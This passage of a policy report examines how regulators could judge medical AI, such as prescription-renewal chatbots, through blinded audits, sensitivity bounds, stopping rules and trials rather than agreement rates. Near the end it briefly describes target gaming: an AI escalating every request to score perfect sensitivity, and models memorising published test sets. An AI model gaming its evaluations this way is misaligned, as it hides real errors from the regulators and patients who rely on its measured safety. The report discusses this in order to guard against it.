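The trial is also weak evidence of what would happen if AI Consult made the decisions. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%. The officers' low agreement with the AI was therefore a poor measure of the advice's quality. Low agreement also makes harm harder to detect, because if officers ignore an AI, patients in both groups get much the same care, and even a dangerous AI could pass a non-inferiority test.

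### A supervised chatbot in Boston

Google's AMIE goes further than AI Consult because it questions patients itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician.

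A supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it, for instance if AMIE's advice might cause harm. Supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in three times with a comment or correction. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The study also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care, so it could not test how AMIE handles some of the most dangerous cases.

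Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who completed the study. The final diagnosis was among the top three for 75% and first for 56%.

Later records are a better standard than a snap judgement, but they were not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the opinion of a clinician who had received AMIE's transcript before the appointment. AMIE tended to be more accurate in those 52 cases. They may have been easier, or AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses.

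Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's treatment plans with the clinicians'. To hide who had written each plan, the researchers used a language model to put both into the same format, a step missing from the K Health study. The blinding worked only partly. Evaluators guessed who had written the plans in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

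The raters found no significant difference in the plans' safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The study had only 98 patients and set no non-inferiority margin, so this result doesn't show that AMIE's plans are as safe as the clinicians'. The clinicians could examine patients and read their records, which AMIE could not. Nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so this part of the study was effectively a silent trial.

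### When outcomes mislead

A regulator ultimately cares about patients' health, but most people recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician does. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of patients in that group were not feeling better a week later. An AI could therefore make many mistakes before they showed up in patients' recovery rates.

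Some outcomes even look better when care is worse. Of the patients given inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were satisfied when they got the drugs they thought they needed. A regulator who counted those visits as failures would therefore have favoured a clinic that gave out unnecessary antibiotics.

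Serious outcomes avoid this problem but are often too rare to reveal modest differences. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 31 deaths or hospital admissions among the patients they analysed, 14 with AI and 17 without. They report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Combining deaths and admissions with milder failures gives more events to analyse, but a fall in return visits could then conceal a rise in deaths.

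Outcomes can also arrive after the software has changed. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026. *Performance across different versions* reports that a newer version of the trial's AI gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% with the older version. The update improved the AI's performance on cancers the radiologists could already find, but not on those they hadn't found at screening.

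Unless patients are randomly assigned to the AI or to doctors, differences between the two groups can make the more dangerous option look safer. Suppose 1,000 patients request prescription renewals, and an AI approves 900 and refers the 100 sickest to doctors. Eighteen of the AI's patients come to harm (2%), as do ten of the doctors' patients (10%), so the AI looks five times as safe. But if only nine of the 900 healthier patients would have come to harm under doctors' care, the AI has doubled their risk.

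None of these studies let an AI act alone and measured what happened to patients. In Sweden, Kenya and Boston, clinicians made the final decisions, and in the IDx-DR trial nobody acted on the AI's results. A clinic could run such a test for prescription renewals by randomly assigning about 4,800 suitable patients to a doctor or to the AI and comparing the harm in each group over the following months. The analysis would have to keep patients the AI escalated in the AI's group, because removing them would leave it with only the easier cases.

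## Which measures regulators should require

No U.S. federal rule yet specifies what evidence a company needs before its AI renews prescriptions without a doctor. Utah wrote its own conditions for its trials, and other states are waiving or rewriting their laws in different ways, so regulators still have time to choose better measures than an agreement rate.

### The rules at the end of 2026

An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Yet according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the FDA had cleared UpDoc's diabetes software, which uses language models to talk to patients, in December 2025. UpDoc's software carries out a treatment plan that a clinician has specified, whereas Doctronic's AI judges whether a treatment is still suitable.

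It is unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. Its executives consider prescription renewals part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. According to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen, the chatbot "should probably be considered a device", which would put it under the FDA's authority.

The FDA is considering assessing an AI somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests followed by checks in clinical settings. It describes this approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that changes no policy. Eglovitch (2026) explains in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency would test the finished product rather than the underlying language model.

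Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two standards of comparison from the paper: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or a median clinician. A panel's consensus repeats any mistake its members share, and comparing an AI with a median clinician requires a reference standard for scoring both.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. The law firm Covington writes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. When the agency began work on AI devices in general, it issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

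The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and their makers must state that accuracy in the instructions. But the Act leaves the choice of measure largely open, so a company might report its system's rate of agreement with experts. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

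### What doctors and scholars propose

The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It wants companies to test their systems on representative patients in varied clinics and to report near misses as well as harm. Near misses, such as an unsafe renewal that a pharmacist stops, are useful evidence because they are more common than injuries.

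Michelle Mello of Stanford pointed out in March that Utah had no plans to have the Doctronic trial independently evaluated or to publish the company's own findings (Stanford Law School, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Utah has since published early results and appointed outside evaluators, which answers part of the criticism.

Mello also objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for errors. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the clause that ruled out malpractice claims and barring the company from applying its damages cap, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, to renewal decisions. A company that has to pay for its mistakes has more reason to look for the ones doctors miss.

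*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) proposes a licensing system with common national standards. The system would include tests for weaknesses typical of language models, such as inventing facts, flattering the user and giving unpredictable answers. Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania, considers board-style exams no longer meaningful, because a model can excel at them and still fail with real patients. Idaho and Iowa lawmakers have advanced licensing bills that require audits, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

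A doctor's licence covers a wide range of work, while the evidence for an AI usually covers a narrow task. A licence for an AI should therefore list the drugs, types of patient and software version that the company has tested.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, known as PHTI, held a workshop for health systems, insurers, developers and officials in November 2025. Its report describes four levels of autonomy, using blood pressure treatment as an example:

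| Level | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood pressure trends | Decides on any change |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change | Approves it first |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells the patient to change the dose | Steps in only if readings cross a safety limit |
| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Has no oversight role |

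Participants wanted regulators to require stronger evidence as the risk rises. They also wanted them to compare an AI with the care patients actually receive, and to set minimum safety levels that could be raised if harm increased.

A more doubtful idea from the workshop is to validate a company's method once and apply the result to later versions. This works for a fixed dosing formula, but an update meant to improve one of a language model's skills can damage another, so the company would need to retest the whole system.

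### The measures and their thresholds

The proposals fit together into a set of requirements, each aimed at a failure that an agreement rate can hide.

| Measure | Failure it catches | Data it needs | How to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for unsafe cases | Missed dangers among many easy approvals | Enough unsafe cases with a sound reference standard | The lower confidence bound must exceed a minimum, such as 95% |
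| Serious-error rate | Rare but grave mistakes | A large random sample, graded for severity | The upper confidence bound must stay below a tolerable rate |
| Results by patient group and case type | Errors concentrated in one group or drug | Extra cases from small groups | Each group must pass; doctors keep reviewing those with too little data |
| Deliberately hard cases | Failures that ordinary cases seldom reveal | A secret test set written by outside experts | No misses on listed emergencies, and a minimum score on the rest |
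| Quality of escalation | Dangerous cases kept from doctors, needless handovers and long waits | The reason, waiting time and result of each handover | Separate limits on missed escalations, needless ones and waiting time |
| Blinded, independent reference decisions | Agreement caused by seeing the AI's answer | Full records and reviewers whom the company doesn't employ | A minimum share of decisions reviewed this way |
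| Outcomes against current practice | Harm that isn't visible in the file | Random assignment and follow-up | A non-inferiority margin fixed beforehand |
| Monitoring, stopping rules and retesting | Decline over time or after an update | Random audits, incident reports and a record of versions | Limits that trigger a pause, fixed before launch |

Confidence bounds matter because a small test can produce a perfect score by luck. The next table shows how many unsafe cases a regulator needs in order to be 95% confident that sensitivity is above a chosen minimum.

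| Unsafe cases the AI misses | Cases needed to show sensitivity above 90% | Cases needed to show sensitivity above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

A trial needs about 2,000 requests to include 59 unsafe ones if 3% of requests are unsafe, and about 12,000 if 0.5% are. Regulators can save time by adding unsafe cases from old records, as long as they use those cases to estimate sensitivity and not overall agreement.

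Under the rule of three, a company needs 3,000 reviewed decisions without a serious error to show, with 95% confidence, that the serious error rate is below one in 1,000. If reviewers find one serious error, the company needs about 4,700 decisions. Regulators should set the tolerable rate based on how many people the system will serve and how often doctors make similar errors.

The FDA's discussion paper has useful ideas for the hard cases. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten areas of testing. They include how quickly an AI escalates when a patient gets worse during a conversation, whether it adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and whether it gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Testers would also try to manipulate the AI. The FDA would count both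 too much and too little escalation as errors, so an AI that sent everyone to the emergency department would fail.

### An audit of 10,000 decisions

An audit can show how many errors occur despite a high agreement rate. Suppose an AI and its reviewing doctors judge the same 10,000 renewal requests and disagree on 200, a 98% agreement rate. Independent reviewers examine all 200 disagreements and a random 500 of the 9,800 agreements. They have full patient records and don't know what the AI or the doctor decided.

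Among the disagreements, the reviewers find that the AI was wrong 120 times and the doctor 80 times. Among the 500 agreements, they find five cases, or 1%, in which both were wrong. Scaling up gives an estimate for all the agreements:

9,800 × 5 / 500 = 98 hidden errors

| | Cases | AI wrong | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Agreements (estimate) | 9,800 | 98 | 98 |
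| Total | 10,000 | 218 (2.2%) | 178 (1.8%) |

A regulator who looked only at the disagreements would put the AI's error rate at 1.2% and miss nearly half of its errors.

The estimate of 98 is imprecise because it is based on five cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 32 to 227 hidden errors, so the AI's total error rate could be between 1.5% and 3.5%. If the reviewers had checked 2,000 agreements and found 20 errors, the estimate would still be 98, but the interval would narrow to about 60 to 150. Even a sample of 500 with no errors would be compatible with up to 59 hidden ones.

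The number of serious errors is even harder to estimate. If one of the five errors was serious, the best estimate is about 20 serious errors among the agreements, but the interval runs from one to 109. Auditors can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from high-risk drugs and then weighting the results.

The comparison between the AI and the doctors is much more certain. When both make the same yes-or-no decision, they are either both right or both wrong, so shared errors don't change the difference between their error counts. The AI made 40 more errors than the doctors (120 − 80) whether the number of hidden errors is 32 or 227. A regulator can therefore find out whether the AI is worse than these doctors by checking only the disagreements, but also has to check a sample of the agreements to find out whether it is safe.

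At 20 minutes per case, the time the K Health adjudicators needed, one reviewer would spend about 233 hours on the 700 cases. If reviewers cost $150 an hour, the audit would add $3.50 to each of the 10,000 decisions. Utah's contract with Doctronic may already require as many reviews, since its last phase includes doctors' review of 5–10% of renewals and the audit covers 7% of decisions. The audit would also require reviewers to be independent, work blind and see full records.

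### Two good uses for the agreement rate

Agreement with experts works well as an early screen because it exposes gross failures before a company spends money on a larger study. Passing the screen should qualify an AI only for the next test.

Agreement is also useful as an alarm after launch. Suppose doctors review a random 500 decisions each month and usually disagree with ten, or 2%. The regulator could require an investigation whenever they disagree with 18 or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1% of months. If the true disagreement rate doubled to 4%, the probability of triggering one would be about 70% in the first month and about 91% within two months.

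But the same alarm would often miss a more dangerous change. If 3% of requests are unsafe and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, the expected number of disagreements rises only from 10 to 14.5. The alarm would go off in about one month in five, even if the doctors noticed every miss. Counting missed unsafe requests separately would reveal the change sooner.

A sudden rise in agreement also deserves attention, because the AI may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking carefully. Planting errors in the AI's output and recording whether doctors catch them can help show which happened.

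### When to stop

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a regulator will pause a system. Without one, officials have to decide under pressure, when the company already has customers and the latest errors can always be attributed to bad luck.

Officials who check the figures every month need to allow for repeated testing. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a safe system has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoid this problem. They compare how well two possible error rates fit the record so far.

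Suppose one serious error in 2,000 decisions is tolerable and one in 500 is not. The score starts at 1. Each serious error multiplies it by four, because such an error is four times as likely at the higher rate. Each correct decision lowers it by about 0.15%. The regulator pauses the system if the score reaches 20, which would happen after:

- three serious errors within about 780 decisions
- four within about 1,700
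- five within about 2,600

If the true rate is one in 2,000 or lower, the chance of ever pausing the system by mistake is at most 5%, no matter how often officials check.

This test counts only reviewed decisions. An AI with the intolerable rate of one in 500 would typically reach the limit after a few thousand of them. If doctors review a tenth of all renewals, the AI would by then have handled tens of thousands of renewals and made dozens of serious errors. Regulators therefore need a second rule for the most serious mistakes, under which one confirmed case pauses renewals of the drug involved until the company has found and fixed the cause.

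After any substantial change to the AI, the developer should run the hard cases again and return to closer review for a time. The company that supplies the underlying language model may change it without the medical company asking, a problem the FDA raises in its paper. The score in the sequential test should also restart from 1, because good results from the old version could otherwise delay a warning about the new one.

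### The cost of delay

Every month of testing can harm people the AI would have helped. Besides the 125,000 deaths a year that Doctronic's co-founder mentioned, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy links missed medication to $100–300 billion a year in avoidable spending. Easier renewals would prevent only part of that harm, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects or cost. But the benefit could be large for a patient who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment.

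Whether to test an AI before deploying it depends on how likely it is to be dangerous. Suppose easier access would prevent 20 serious harms a year. A good AI would cause five a year through its mistakes, and a dangerous one would cause 100. A six-month test can distinguish the two, and the regulator considers effects over three years.

| Chance that the AI is bad | Net harms prevented by launching at once | Net harms prevented by testing first |
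|---|---|---|
| 20% | −12 | 30 |
| 2% | 39 | 37 |

With these numbers, testing first is better unless the regulator is at least 97% sure that the AI is good. That assumes nobody would notice a bad AI after launch. If monitoring reliably stopped a bad AI within six months, launching immediately would be better as long as the regulator was more than about 84% sure.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of the software. But Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to make such exchanges in practice. They also depend on the monitoring being carried out. MedTech Dive reports that patients want stronger reporting after approval, but medical device companies oppose universal monitoring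 requirements.

In Utah, the choice is less stark than in the example because patients can already get renewals while doctors check each one. More testing delays the lower costs and growth that autonomy could bring, but it doesn't leave current users without their medicine. A regulator can also grant autonomy for some drugs as soon as the evidence on them is good enough, and keep collecting data on the rest.

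Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, as Mello points out. Faster renewals may therefore lead patients to miss preventive care such as blood pressure checks, and a trial should also record whether this happens.

### Comparison with ordinary care

Utah's May memorandum compared Doctronic with ordinary care, in which doctors often renew prescriptions with little information. PHTI's participants also rejected comparisons with idealised care, since only about half of patients receive it.

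This is a good reason to compare an AI with ordinary care, but the regulator then has to measure ordinary care too. The same blinded reviewers could judge a random sample of renewals by human doctors, including those approved in a hurry. If doctors wrongly renew 2% of prescriptions and the AI 1%, patients may be better off with the AI even though it still makes mistakes.

The memorandum also contains reasons for caution. An emergency department doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, whereas Doctronic's AI has only a text conversation and a record of dispensed drugs. The office also acknowledged that people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. Comparing error rates could therefore mislead unless the company assigns patients at random or reviewers account for those differences.

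A regulator can reasonably hold an AI to a higher standard than doctors meet when software could easily prevent a failure. For example, if busy doctors often miss a dangerous drug interaction that a database would catch, the regulator can require the AI to catch it every time.

### Small companies and gamed targets

A start-up may be unable to pay for a trial with thousands of patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. Innolitics says that the cost of gathering evidence before launch can bankrupt companies.

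Regulators can lower the cost of testing without lowering the standard. A public body could maintain one set of hard cases for every developer, and several companies could share a panel of reviewers. Developers could start with old records and silent trials, and pay for a randomised trial only if the stakes warranted it. A small company could limit its first product to a few drugs so that it needed far fewer cases. But a missed drug interaction is just as dangerous to a patient whether the company has ten employees or 10,000, so company size shouldn't change the limit on serious errors.

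A fixed target also encourages companies to improve the score instead of the care. An AI can reach 100% sensitivity by escalating every request, and a developer can train a model on a published test until it has memorized the answers. The FDA's paper acknowledges the second problem, which it calls contamination.

The best protection against gaming is to use measures that are hard to game all at once. Escalating every case raises sensitivity but exceeds the limit on needless escalations, and refusing difficult patients increases the count of people turned away. The regulator should draw the audit sample after the AI has made its decisions, so that the company can't treat those cases differently. It should also replace some of the hard cases regularly. Companies could still game the measures, which is one reason to keep checking patients' outcomes.

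### Matching the evidence to the stakes

It would be wasteful to require all eight measures for every use of AI. The FDA's paper sorts uses by how independently the AI acts and how bad a wrong answer would be. According to Innolitics, the agency places an AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both act alone. Covington notes that the paper doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require. One possible scale is:

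| Stakes | Examples | Evidence before the AI decides alone | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to reverse | Hiding spam, sorting routine documents | An agreement screen and a small blinded audit | Random samples and an easy way to appeal |
| Moderate | Renewing a low-risk drug for a stable patient | Bounds on sensitivity and serious errors, hard cases and a full audit | Monthly audits and stopping rules |
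| High | Renewing a blood thinner, starting a new drug | All of the above and a trial of patients' outcomes | Larger audits and regular visits to a doctor |
| Grave and hard to reverse | Ordering stroke treatment, jailing a defendant | A person should keep the decision unless strong evidence shows that this causes more harm | Review of every case |

Utah already adjusts its requirements this way in the Doctronic trial. For three drugs that prevent clots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed an initial 30-day supply, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a review every six months, with recent laboratory results on file. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These conditions protect patients even if the AI misses a problem.

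Most of the measures also apply to content moderation, but "serious" needs a different meaning there. Wrongly hiding a joke is easy to undo, but leaving up a credible threat or deleting a shop's only account may not be. A regulator could require a platform to report sensitivity on a random sample of posts, weighted by how many people saw each one, with separate results for every language. Because the rules are in dispute, the reviewers should include members of the affected communities. The EU's reporting rules already require accuracy figures, so the main change would be to specify the sample and the reference standard.

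For document review, courts could ask for a lower confidence bound on recall and a blinded check of rejected documents, with the effort in proportion to the value of the case. For decisions about people's rights, a regulator should also require reasons that the parties can challenge and a judge who has the time and authority to reject the AI's advice, because no accuracy figure can show that a defendant had a fair hearing. The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk the systems that help judges interpret facts and law.
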